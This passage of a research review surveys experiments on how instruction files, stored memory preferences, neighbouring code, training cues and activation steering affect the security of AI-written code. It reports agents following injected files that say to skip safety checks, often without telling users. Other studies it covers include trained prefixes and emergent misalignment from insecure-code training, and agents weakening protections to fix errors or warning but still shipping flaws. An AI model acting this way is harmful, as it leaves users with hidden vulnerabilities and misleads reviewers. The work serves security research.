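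The average could also hide real effects that cancel out. A file might lead an agent to drop a check in one task but add one in another because the file drew its attention to checks. A single run per task can't distinguish such effects from ordinary variation. Repeating each task many times would, and Santos de Moura and colleagues plan at least three runs. They also plan to add a harmless instruction file as a control, since any long file might change the code.

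The experiment should have made harm easier to detect, because each file targeted the flaw in its task and no other instruction file competed with it. But a file can only remove a check that the agent would otherwise have written, so harm can't show up in tasks that the agent already fails without the file.

If agents obeyed any text phrased as an order, these files should have done obvious damage, and the forceful version should have done the most. Agents lost 25 to 49 points in the ETH study's insecure C and C++ projects, which suggests that they copy code with a missing check more readily than they follow general advice to leave checks out. The comparison is rough, because the two studies tested different models and the ETH study included only tasks with closely similar code nearby.

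### What the agents told the user

Claude Code named the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one task, it told the user that it had left out further safety checks because CLAUDE.md called for this, and it warned that malformed input could still crash the program. The code was vulnerable, but a reviewer who read the message would have known about the weakness and its apparent source. OpenAI asks for similar disclosure from its own models, none of which took part in the study.

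Qwen and DeepSeek rarely named the file in their final messages but mentioned it far more often in their reasoning. In its reasoning, DeepSeek called the forceful version an attack in a third of its sessions and never called the mild version one. The forceful version made the agent more suspicious but no more obedient. Claude Code never called either version an attack, but its logs contain only summaries of its reasoning.

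In 18 sessions across all agents, the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning. It named the file in its final message in only four of those sessions, so most users would not have learned of the suspicion. The suspicion also did not reliably lead to secure code. In one task, DeepSeek decided to disregard the file as "an adversarial instruction" but still wrote vulnerable code, though it had written secure code without the file.

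The file may have influenced the agent in that case despite its decision, but the agent could equally have ignored the file and made a mistake that it sometimes makes anyway. The totals don't help much, since security was worse than in the runs without a file in three of the 18 sessions, better in two and unchanged in the rest. Santos de Moura and colleagues are right that a user can't treat such a remark as a guarantee, but 18 sessions are too few to show whether recognising a bad instruction makes the code any safer.

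### Preferences stored in memory

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT can also store facts and preferences about a user and apply them in later conversations. This memory resembles a personal instruction file, except that the user may have forgotten what is in it. A programmer who switches off a security check while debugging might tell the assistant that they prefer it off, and the assistant might apply that preference months later to code that customers will use.

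In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such preferences using 194 short programming tasks in five languages. For each task, they took the insecure pattern from a known bad solution and had the assistant remember that the user preferred it for ease of debugging. They then requested the code three times in new conversations and ran functional and security tests on it.

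Vulnerable code became more common in every combination of assistant and language. On the 100 Python tasks, the average rate rose by 13.8 percentage points for ChatGPT, 11.3 for Gemini, 4.7 for Grok and 2.7 for Qwen. The largest increase was on the 19 Go tasks, where Qwen's rate rose from about 49% to 99%. These averages overstate how often a single answer would be vulnerable, because they include a measure that counts a task as vulnerable if any of its two or three attempts is. The rates for Qwen and Grok rose far more in the other languages than in Python, and the reason is unclear. The ChatGPT and Gemini results come from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the summer of 2025, and both models are now old.

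The effect looks much larger than that of the discouraging instruction files, most likely because the preferences were so specific. Each one named the function or setting that would make the next task insecure, whereas the instruction files gave general advice that an agent had to apply to unfamiliar code. The user also stated each preference explicitly, so the model did not have to infer it from the state of a project. It did have to infer how long the preference lasted. "For ease of debugging" suggests a temporary need, but the models often treated it as permanent.

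They didn't always do so. In one case, the user had a stored preference for comparing signatures with the ordinary `==` operator, which can leak information through its timing. ChatGPT mentioned the preference in a comment but used a comparison designed to prevent the leak.

Chen and colleagues also gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same preferences in two other places, the user's request and the system prompt. The table shows results for single answers to the Python tasks. The silent share is the share of all answers that were vulnerable and had no security warning. It was calculated from the published rates.

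| Where the preference was | ChatGPT, vulnerable | ChatGPT, vulnerable and silent | Gemini, vulnerable | Gemini, vulnerable and silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (chat product) | 53.0% | 41% | 55.0% | 47% |
| Long-term memory | 64.0% | 46% | 70.3% | 60% |
| User's request | 61.3% | 20% | 62.0% | 26% |
| Nowhere (direct access to the model) | 50.3% | 40% | 54.3% | 41% |
| System prompt | 57.7% | 35% | 62.3% | 36% |

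The chat products don't let users write system prompts, so the researchers used direct access for those. The last row should therefore be compared with the row above it.

A preference made the code less secure wherever it appeared, but its position had a much stronger effect on what the models told the user. ChatGPT warned about 67% of its vulnerable answers when the preference was in the request and 28% when it was in memory. Gemini's figures were 58% and 15%. The models also rarely disclosed that a memory had influenced them. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%, while both mentioned a preference in the request more than 56% of the time.

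Chen and colleagues conclude that insecure memories weaken the models' tendency to warn users. Their figures don't quite support this, because the share of vulnerable answers with a warning rose slightly for both models, from 22.0% to 27.6% for ChatGPT and from 13.9% to 15.2% for Gemini. The researchers argue that this share rose by less than the vulnerability rate did, but the first is a percentage of vulnerable answers and the second a percentage of all answers, so the two increases can't be meaningfully compared. The contrast between insecure choices in memory and those in the request is much better evidence of a problem. A model that warns users about an insecure choice they have just made should have even more reason to warn them about one they may have forgotten.

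Stored preferences were also hard to displace. ChatGPT's vulnerability rate stayed just as high when the researchers stored 14 harmless preferences, about matters such as naming and documentation, alongside the insecure one. Adding a preference that didn't contradict the insecure one never removed it. When a new preference directly contradicted it, ChatGPT replaced the old entry. Gemini kept both entries, but its code became about as secure as it had been without the insecure preference.

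### Rules that call for secure code

The same study tested a protective rule, a general instruction to consider security risks and write the code securely. The researchers either added it to the request or stored it in memory beside the insecure preference. They chose Python tasks in which the insecure preference had made the code vulnerable, 29 for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini.

| | ChatGPT, vulnerable | ChatGPT, working | Gemini, vulnerable | Gemini, working |
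|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure preference only | 53.4% | 77.8% | 53.8% | 75.4% |
| With the rule in the request | 29.0% | 61.9% | 20.2% | 69.4% |
| With the rule in memory | 21.8% | 65.5% | 34.1% | 76.6% |

The rule cut the vulnerability rate substantially whether it was in memory or in the request. ChatGPT did better with the rule in memory and Gemini with it in the request, so neither position is better in general. The exact sizes of the reductions are doubtful because Chen and colleagues describe these as tasks where the preference caused a vulnerability, yet in about 41% of them none of the three attempts with the preference was vulnerable.

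The rule also reduced the share of ChatGPT's code that worked by 12 to 16 percentage points. In one failure, the model wrote its own list of packages the program could use, and the program then rejected valid input. Farinha's security requirements led to a similar drop in working code.

Since every task also had an insecure preference in memory, the experiment measures how well a protective rule counteracts that preference. It doesn't show how much the rule would improve code in an ordinary project. The models also answered short, separate requests and had no repository to search.

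Chen and colleagues recommend keeping harmful preferences out of memory. They had a model review each preference before the assistant stored it, and it caught every insecure one. But they report no test of this filter on harmless preferences, and a filter that rejected everything would have scored just as well. They could easily run this test with the harmless entries from their experiment on crowded memories.

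The experiments with requests and retrieved code offer some guidance on protective files in a repository. In CASE-Bench, showing models the project's own safeguards helped far more than a general reminder. The third line of the example file, which names the function that enforces the billing rule, should therefore help more than a line asking for secure code. It gives the agent a fact it might not find by searching. The second line could help by countering old joined queries that the agent would otherwise copy.

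An experiment on instruction files would need a neutral file of the same length for comparison. Yan cites research in which adding rules to an instruction file helped agents, but the benefit was not closely related to the rules' content. Without a neutral file as a control, a team might credit its security rules with an improvement that any set of rules would have produced.

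## Experiments on training and on the inside of models

The experiments described so far compared models' prompts with the code they wrote. Other researchers have trained models to respond to a cue, or measured and altered the numbers a model computes while it handles code. Training experiments show how strongly a cue could control the security of a model's code, but a model without that training may respond to the same cue differently or not at all.

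### Learned prefixes

In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) trained short signals that switch one model between writing secure and insecure code. Tessa and colleagues later used altered comments to test this method, called SVEN, and other defences.

As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token, and it uses the activations of earlier tokens to compute those of later ones. SVEN, a method by He and Vechev, places a learned prefix of extra activations before the first token of the prompt, as if the model had already read something. The prefix doesn't correspond to any words. The researchers trained one prefix for secure code and one for vulnerable code, and left the model unchanged. The prefixes added only about 0.1% to the model's size.

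The training data came from 803 security fixes in public projects, each with a vulnerable and a secure version of the same function. Suppose a fix replaces a joined query with a parameterized one. Only the edited tokens make the function secure, so the training treats them differently from the rest. For each token that belongs to the secure version, it tries to increase this fraction:

P(token | secure prefix) / (P(token | secure prefix) + P(token | vulnerable prefix))

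If the token has a probability of 0.6 after the secure prefix and 0.2 after the vulnerable one, the fraction is 0.75. For code that the fix did not change, the training penalises both prefixes for changing the model's original predictions, so that the model can still write working code.

The table gives results for CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. CodeQL checked the security of programs that compiled or parsed. The last column comes from a separate set of ordinary programming problems.

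| | Secure, 9 flaw types used in training | Secure, 4 other types | Secure, 13 further types | Ordinary problems solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% | 14.0% |
| Secure prefix | 92.3% | 77.1% | 57.3% | 11.7% |
| Vulnerable prefix | 36.8% | 44.7% | 44.8% | 12.5% |

CodeGen could evidently write secure code much more often than it did by default. One task was to return an item from a three-item list if the requested position was in bounds. The original model often checked only that the position was below 3, so a negative number could crash the program. With the secure prefix, it almost always checked both bounds. But the prefix also seems to have taught the model particular defences, because the gain was only 8 points on the 13 further types of flaw.

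When He and Vechev used the comment "The following code is secure" instead of a prefix, it had no effect on security. The prefixes, however, overrode the surrounding text. In every variant of Pearce's SQL task that the researchers tried, including some with changes to the nearby code, all of the model's programs were secure with one prefix and at most 1.6% were secure with the other. Without a prefix, the results varied from one variant to the next, as Copilot's had. A quarter of the training programs involved SQL injection, so the prefixes should work best on this flaw.

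### Later defences and their costs

He and Vechev measured security and function on different problems, so their results don't show how often the code was both working and secure. Later tests of such defences measured this, and the results were much less encouraging. The group behind SVEN followed it with SafeCoder in 2024. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) ran two SafeCoder models on two test sets in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*.

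| Model and test set | Working, original model | Working and secure, original model | Working, SafeCoder | Working and secure, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, CWEval | 40.5% | 19.0% | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral, CWEval | 40.4% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 12.1% |
| CodeLlama, CodeGuard+ | 68.1% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 25.5% |
| Mistral, CodeGuard+ | 73.2% | 44.2% | 65.6% | 49.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, SafeCoder broke so much code that fewer programs were both secure and working than before. The test may have put the method at a disadvantage, because SafeCoder trains models to follow instructions, while the tasks here were to complete unfinished code. Wendlinger and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

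CodeGuard+ is also the name of a defence that forces a model's output to include code that developers have listed as safe. It raised the share of Llama 3.1's code that was both working and secure from 49.7% to 59.2% on the test set made by the defence's developers, but only from 13.6% to 15.9% on CWEval. Adding a plain comment above the task to stress security did worse. The share of working code from the small model StarCoder2 fell from 73% to 20% with such a comment, and Wendlinger and colleagues found that models often responded by writing only more comments.

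Tessa and colleagues didn't test the same models without the defences, so their study doesn't show how much the defences contributed to the very low shares of working and secure code. Their strictest count, which also required a program to pass every scanner, is unreliable because it gives SafeCoder 10.2%, even though only 3.0% of its programs passed the unit tests.

In one test of whether models write less secure code for users who seem inexperienced, the comments in the prompts were rewritten as casual questions from a novice. The share of code that passed CodeQL fell by 9 points for SVEN and by 2.7 points for SafeCoder. On another set of tasks, the same change reduced the share of attempts in which SafeCoder produced any code from 73% to 46%. The unfamiliar phrasing seems to have disrupted the model generally, so these results are poor evidence that it wrote less secure code because it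 took the user for a beginner.

### Training on insecure code with and without a reason

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on coding requests whose answers all contained insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The trained model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

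Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same answers, but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as examples for a class on secure programming. This model did not become broadly misaligned. Only the requests had changed, so the difference had to come from them. The researchers suggested that giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies bad intentions, while writing it for a teacher who asked for it does not.

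This is some of the best evidence that models pick up on what a context implies about intent, because both datasets should have had the same effect if only the code mattered. However, the intent here is that of the assistant writing the code, while the implicit-instruction account is about the wishes of a project's owner. The effect also came from training on many examples, and a model that can learn from such a difference in training won't necessarily draw the corresponding conclusion when it reads one carelessly written repository.

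A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), makes the result harder to interpret. They asked GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom data the usual unrelated questions, but added that the answers were for class materials and served a legitimate purpose. The share of answers that other models judged misaligned rose from near zero to 7.1%. With the same wording, it stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. For GPT-4o models trained on the classroom data, it was only 0.3%.

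Mentioning a class led GPT-4.1 to give hostile answers about other subjects, which should not have happened if it had learned only that flawed examples are fine when a teacher wants them. The stated reason seems instead to have tied some of the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found the same pattern with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". In the same paper, models trained with the classroom requests still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without a reason, so the reason apparently changed their general behaviour but not how securely they programmed.

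Cues unrelated to anyone's intentions can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to format each answer as a Python string. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The Python format resembles the coding tasks on which the model had learned to write insecure code.

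In another experiment, the researchers used a system prompt during training that gave a reason for the bad code: "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Developers use this technique, called inoculation prompting, so that a model learns to link bad behaviour to the prompt and behaves normally without it. GPT-4.1 behaved much better without a system prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought some of the misalignment back.

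As the association account predicts, even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the trained behavior. In a test that didn't involve code, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to take on Adolf Hitler's persona under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Some of the models then claimed to be Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the results varied widely between training runs.

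The effect depends on how the model was trained. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using answers it had written itself under the same instruction. The exact training prompt then still caused misalignment in 11.6% of answers, but prompts with a similar or opposite meaning caused none. Some training at AI companies also uses a model's own answers, so accidental triggers may be weaker in commercial models than in these experiments.

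Anyone who controls a model's training can also make it write flawed code only when a chosen cue is present. Ordinary training could accidentally create weaker links between a cue and flawed code, as CrowdStrike suspects happened with DeepSeek-R1. Training a model to respond to a cue this way shows that such a link is possible, but doesn't show that ordinary models have one.

### Signals of security in ordinary models

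Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to find out what information the activations contain. If a probe can predict whether the code is secure, the activations contain that information, though the model may not be using it.

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, looked for such information before the model had written any code. They made thousands of small changes to task descriptions, some of only a single letter, and gave the altered descriptions to three open coding models with 30 to 70 billion parameters. They then ran functional and security tests on the resulting code.

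In one task, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out a check on where an archive's files end up, so a malicious archive could write files outside the intended folder. Overall, small changes reduced security more than they improved it. The researchers tried 18 changes to each word or part of a word, and in most places only a few affected security. If typing errors affected security by suggesting a careless author, most of the 18 should have had similar effects. The misspellings in Pearce's experiment may therefore have affected security without suggesting anything about the author.

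The probes read the activations at the end of the description and predicted whether the code would be both working and secure. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a good outcome above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The average score was about 0.70, with 0.753 for flaws in handling input, such as SQL injection, and 0.674 for unsafe defaults, such as a weak algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines the overall structure of a function early, including whether it will have an input check, but selects an algorithm only when it reaches the line that uses it.

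This is plausible, but the probes may have detected something simpler. The researchers trained each probe on altered versions of a single task, and changes to the same word could appear in both the training and test data. The probe might therefore have learned which words in the task's description were risky to change. Probes that predicted only whether the code would work did about equally well, so much of the probes' signal may relate to failure in general. The researchers also sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand after training the probes, which makes the difference between the groups less certain.

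*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) provides evidence from the writing stage. It uses safe and vulnerable answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the same Python requests. Probes on the activations from these answers identified the vulnerable ones with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the type of flaw. Because each pair of answers had the same prompt, the probes could not rely on differences in wording between requests.

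Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that coding models are "often aware" of security flaws while they write them. They showed models pairs of secure and insecure programs and calculated the average difference in activations between choosing one and choosing the other, which gave them a direction they associate with security. When a model wrote a password function with MD5, an outdated algorithm, its activations at the insecure code pointed the opposite way. In the main text, however, they give only this example and don't report how often this happens.

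The word "aware" also suggests more than either experiment can establish. Safe and vulnerable programs often differ in obvious ways, such as the name of a function. A probe could succeed by detecting the name "MD5" in the activations, even if they didn't represent the danger of using it. A stricter test uses kinds of flaws that were absent from the probe's training data.

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, ran such a test on models reading finished code. He trained probes on four types of flaw in Python, then showed five open models 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each with its fix. The probes rated the vulnerable version as riskier in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When he asked the same models for a yes-or-no verdict, they gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs. The activations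 held a little more information than the written answers, although the much newer agents in the ETH Zurich study often identified the flaws in their own code when asked.

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) found a similar limit in eight models reading C code. Their activations ranked the vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code fairly reliably, but probes that labeled single pieces of code scored at most 0.648 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. This matters for a model writing a function, because it has no corrected version to compare with its own.

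A small model's internal state therefore contains some information about a flaw as the model writes it, at least for familiar types of flaw. There is much weaker evidence that the model has a general internal signal for flaws that fails to change what it writes.

### Changing the signals

A probe can find information that has no influence on what the model writes. To find which parts of the model do influence its output, Yan and Yao switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They did this one head at a time and measured how much the model's preference for a safe answer over a vulnerable one changed. The heads whose activations best revealed whether code was safe were no more likely than others to affect this preference. This test covered only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024, so a relationship could still exist across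 the whole model.

Researchers can also add a security direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering. Wendlinger and colleagues did this with six open models, and the share of code that was both working and secure rose by 0.9 to 7.5 points. Subtracting the direction lowered the share in four of the models and raised it slightly in the other two. The models' internal representation of security seems to have some influence of its own on the code they write, but steering with this single direction changes the code's security far less than SVEN's prefixes appeared to.

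The steering studies provide only limited evidence that models have a single internal setting for how careful to be, which a careless context could turn down, causing many kinds of flaws at once. The security directions that Wendlinger and colleagues found for Python, C++ and Java were similar, which suggests something general. But they had little in common with a direction for whether code works, so a context full of ordinary bugs wouldn't necessarily affect security. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), which studies steering for cryptographic code, notes that it is still unclear whether steering against one type of flaw also works on others.

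Yan and Yao got larger effects by choosing the attention heads that influenced the answer and adding two directions, one for security and one for working code. They compared this method with listing pitfalls in the prompt. They used CodeQL to check whether the code was vulnerable and GPT-4.1 to judge whether it would work.

| Type of flaw | Original: vulnerable / working | Pitfalls in prompt: vulnerable / working | Steering: vulnerable / working |
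|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% / 72.9% | 21.4% / 51.4% | 30.0% / 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% / 90.2% | 15.7% / 86.3% | 3.9% / 82.3% |
| Running user input as code | 51.0% / 25.5% | 25.5% / 13.7% | 37.2% / 27.5% |
| Skipped certificate checks | 5.9% / 41.2% | 9.8% / 33.3% | 7.8% / 60.8% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 64.7% / 58.8% | 11.8% / 15.7% | 0.0% / 94.1% |

The steering figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the settings that did best on these same questions, and there were only 51 to 70 questions for each flaw. When they chose the settings on separate data, steering still beat the original model on four of the five flaws. The list of pitfalls usually made code more secure too, but far less of the code worked, much as with the lists of requirements in Farinha's study.

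Yan and Yao also checked whether the list changed the activations in the same way as steering. The list moved the activations a long way, but almost at right angles to the security direction. Yan and Yao conclude that prompting and steering affect different parts of the model's computation. If so, a security request in the prompt may work by supplying specific instructions, without making the model more careful in general.

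The angle alone doesn't prove this, because a list of pitfalls also adds new words and topics to the prompt. These all change the activations, so a small shift towards security could be hidden in a much larger change. The researchers could test for it by removing only that shift, leaving the list in place, and checking whether the code became less secure. The same method could be used with an insecure neighbouring function instead of the list, but Yan and Yao's tasks were isolated functions with no surrounding repository.

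## Evidence from developers at work and from deployed tools

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the context and judged the model's unedited answer. At work, a programmer decides which files to open, what to ask for and whether to keep the answer. An effect measured in the laboratory could therefore shrink or grow before any code reaches users. Studies of real use include these decisions, but the researchers rarely control the context. If careful programmers keep cleaner projects and also check an assistant's code more closely, their code will be more secure even if the context has no effect.

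### Programmers and their prompts

The best-known user study is now mainly of historical interest because it used a 2022 version of OpenAI's Codex. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, most of them students, five short programming tasks with security risks. They randomly assigned 33 to work with the assistant and 14 without it. Everyone could search the web.

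| Task | Secure answers, with assistant | Secure answers, without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to an SQL database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks but was more confident that its code was secure. The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points in its results. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience and for the number of statistical tests, no single task showed a significant difference. If assistance had no effect, a combined difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

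The SQL result, the closest to the running example, is also less certain than it looks. Perry and colleagues report that 36% of the assisted participants wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others, and call the difference significant. But their results table lists 21% for the unassisted group, or three people instead of one, and only 21% is consistent with the other percentages they report for the task. With three people, the difference would not be significant.

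The study is more relevant to context because participants chose what to put in the prompt. Some described the task, some supplied the first line of the function, and some included helper functions, which do a small part of the job. These were the most common kinds of prompt behind secure answers that used the assistant's code. Prompts that reused the assistant's previous output were common behind accepted answers but much rarer behind secure ones. One participant repeatedly fed the assistant's code back to it and so stayed with the signing library it had first suggested.

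Perry and colleagues conclude that people who put more work into their prompts were more likely to end up with secure code, but the participants' knowledge of security may explain both. A participant who knows that building queries by joining strings is dangerous might describe the task more precisely, reject such a query when the assistant offers one, and repair whatever is left. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. Likewise, participants may have reused the assistant's output because they were stuck, and the reuse may not be what made their code insecure.

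The same problem affects a finding about temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. On the SQL task, 20% of participants who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 47% of those who left it alone. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that people who are comfortable with programming tools may write safer code. But they point out that if this were the explanation, participants who changed the maximum answer length should also have given more secure answers, and the results for that setting were mixed. Researchers could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the person by running all the participants' prompts through the model again and judging its unedited answers.

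In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a milder conclusion with another Codex model. They gave students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C and analysed the code of the 58 who took part. Students with the AI assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without it. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Those shares don't show which source was safer, because that also depends on how much code came from each.

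The two studies' findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, since Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their C task. Writing about the study four years later in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), Sandoval thinks the answer could be the opposite for web applications, where injection and login flaws are more common. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) found no significant effect of Copilot on the types of flaw in its participants' code.

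In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers each write two Java programs, one with Copilot running GPT-4o and one without it. For the harder program, which reads a user's Gmail account with permission, 20 of the 22 developers using Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 working without it. Copilot did not significantly improve security, and none of the programs in either group was fully secure.

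The developers knew that the researchers would judge security, yet only two deliberately raised it in their prompts. One of them told Copilot that it was a security expert. Copilot's answer contained all three flaws the researchers were looking for in that task, including code that accepted any server's certificate. When the developer asked it to check the code again for security, Copilot fixed the certificate flaw.

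Mousavi and colleagues then reopened 38 of the participants' conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. Every conversation got the same request, so the careful users' other habits can't explain the changes. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol, but only 42% of the cases where the program never checked the server's name. In the Gmail program, Copilot warned about passwords and keys that developers had already stored unsafely, but it left them in place. The study had no control request to improve the code without mentioning security, so the effect of mentioning security can't be separated from the effect of a second attempt.

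These studies all tested assistants that suggest code or answer questions. There seem to be no comparable studies that measure security when people work with agents. This gap matters because an agent finds most of its own context, so a careful user has less control over what it reads.

### Copilot with an insecure file open

The most widely shared example of the neighbour effect in a real product comes from Snyk, a company that sells security scanners. Degges (2024), in *Copilot amplifies insecure codebases by replicating vulnerabilities in your projects*, asked Copilot for a database query that matches a user's input against a product's name or description. Copilot wrote a parameterized query. He then edited a file in a neighbouring tab to include a query built by joining strings, and made the same request. This time Copilot also built its query by joining strings.

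Pearce's experiment put the insecure query in the same file, while Degges adds an example in which Copilot itself fetched the flaw from another file. Copilot's second answer also used different names and a different way of querying the database, as it might if it had used the neighbouring query as a template. But the demonstration has only one request before the change and one after it. If Copilot ignored the neighbouring tab and wrote a vulnerable query by joining strings 37% of the time, the average rate in Pearce's altered files without an extra query, a safe answer followed by a vulnerable one would still appear in about 23% of such demonstrations. Snyk also had a commercial reason to publish a striking case.

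Hannaford (2025) compares Copilot's output in a whole project that follows secure coding practices with its output in one that has known vulnerabilities. His paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, is titled *Do AI Coding Assistants Make Bad Coders Worse?* and recommends careful prompts and starting new projects from secure templates. The study design is useful, but the published summary gives no sample size or measured difference, so it provides no estimate of the effect. Two whole projects can also differ in many ways besides security, a problem that the ETH Zurich group avoided.

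### Applications built almost entirely by prompting

In vibe coding, a user describes an application and an agent writes nearly all of it. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 GitHub applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They picked 200 at random from those that were online, used agents to look for flaws, and had two people confirm that each flaw was exploitable. They found 1,186 flaws, with at least one in 91% of the 200 applications. Missing or incomplete permission checks were the most common type, followed by injection and login flaws.

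The researchers read the code, its comments and its history to work out how each flaw had arisen.

| Probable origin | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The code broke a security rule that the user had not stated | 658 | 55.5% |
| The design was suitable only for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| A protection covered some parts of the application but not others | 110 | 9.3% |
| The agent weakened a protection to fix a visible error | 100 | 8.4% |
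| The agent left a security step to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| Temporary code stayed in the finished application | 50 | 4.2% |
| The agent relied on an invented technical detail | 13 | 1.1% |
| The agent followed an insecure instruction | 9 | 0.8% |

Most of the flaws therefore trace to requirements that nobody wrote down. Explicit bad instructions look rare, but the nine cases are a minimum, because the researchers could count an instruction only if it had survived in the repository, and users' original requests were mostly unavailable. In one case, the agent followed an instruction in a CLAUDE.md file to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed amount, and then publish it with the code.

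Earlier code mattered in at least some of the other cases. One application's login page had a TODO comment saying that the password check would come later, and the application went online accepting any password. In another case, the agent wrote a check for a new group of pages but left 11 older request handlers open. The same category includes new code that lacked a protection used everywhere else in the project. The agent left the protection out despite having those good examples, so a team can expect only limited safety from an agent copying existing code.

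The list has no category for copied flaws. If an agent wrote one insecure handler and then used it as the template for ten more, the researchers would probably have counted all eleven as breaking an unstated rule. So the study can't show how often agents copied flaws within an application.

The flaw rate it reports fell from 0.85 per thousand lines in the smallest applications to 0.22 in the largest. If each flaw made the next more likely, the rate should have risen with size, so this is evidence against rapid spread. The evidence is weak because larger applications may contain more harmless code, and the agents searching them may have missed more of their flaws.

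Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 70 of the flaws. They restored each application to its state just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They varied one thing at a time, ran each version three times, and checked by hand whether the flaw had returned.

| Change | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None (short request, GPT-5.6 Terra) | 25.7% |
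| Request for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Reusable set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |

Asking for code that was "ready for production" more than halved the rate, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The phrase describes only the code's purpose, and the agent has to work out what that requires, so this is the most direct evidence so far that a model can infer how much security a user wants. A general response to words about quality is a less likely explanation, because asking for well-structured code had little effect.

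The phrase also reduced flaws caused by unstated rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. Like BaxBench's general reminder, it contains no security facts, so GPT-5.6 Terra must have already learned most of the rules, even though Deng and colleagues classify these flaws as defects of knowledge.

Association could still explain part of the result, and requesting code that is not meant for production would help test this. The experiment also didn't change the repository, so it doesn't show whether a model would make a similar inference from a careless project.

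The detailed technical request had the opposite effect and raised the rate by 20 points. This is a reason for caution about Perry's correlation, because here the researchers controlled the prompts and more detail made the code worse. They suggest that the agent followed the specification more literally and used less judgment of its own. The details may also have described a design that was already unsafe. A detailed prompt is not necessarily a careful one, and a careful user may be better at noticing which details are dangerous.

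In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent mentioned the risk in the record of its work but still delivered insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix.

### Flaws in real commits

Public repositories hold both AI-written changes and the code that was there before, so researchers could use them to test whether flawed projects receive flawed changes. Most studies of such changes have instead counted the flaws in them. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools and found no identifiable flaw in 87.9% of them. More than nine in ten of these files came from ChatGPT, which at the time usually had access only to what a programmer pasted into the chat, so they are poor evidence of how a repository's existing code affects AI-written changes.

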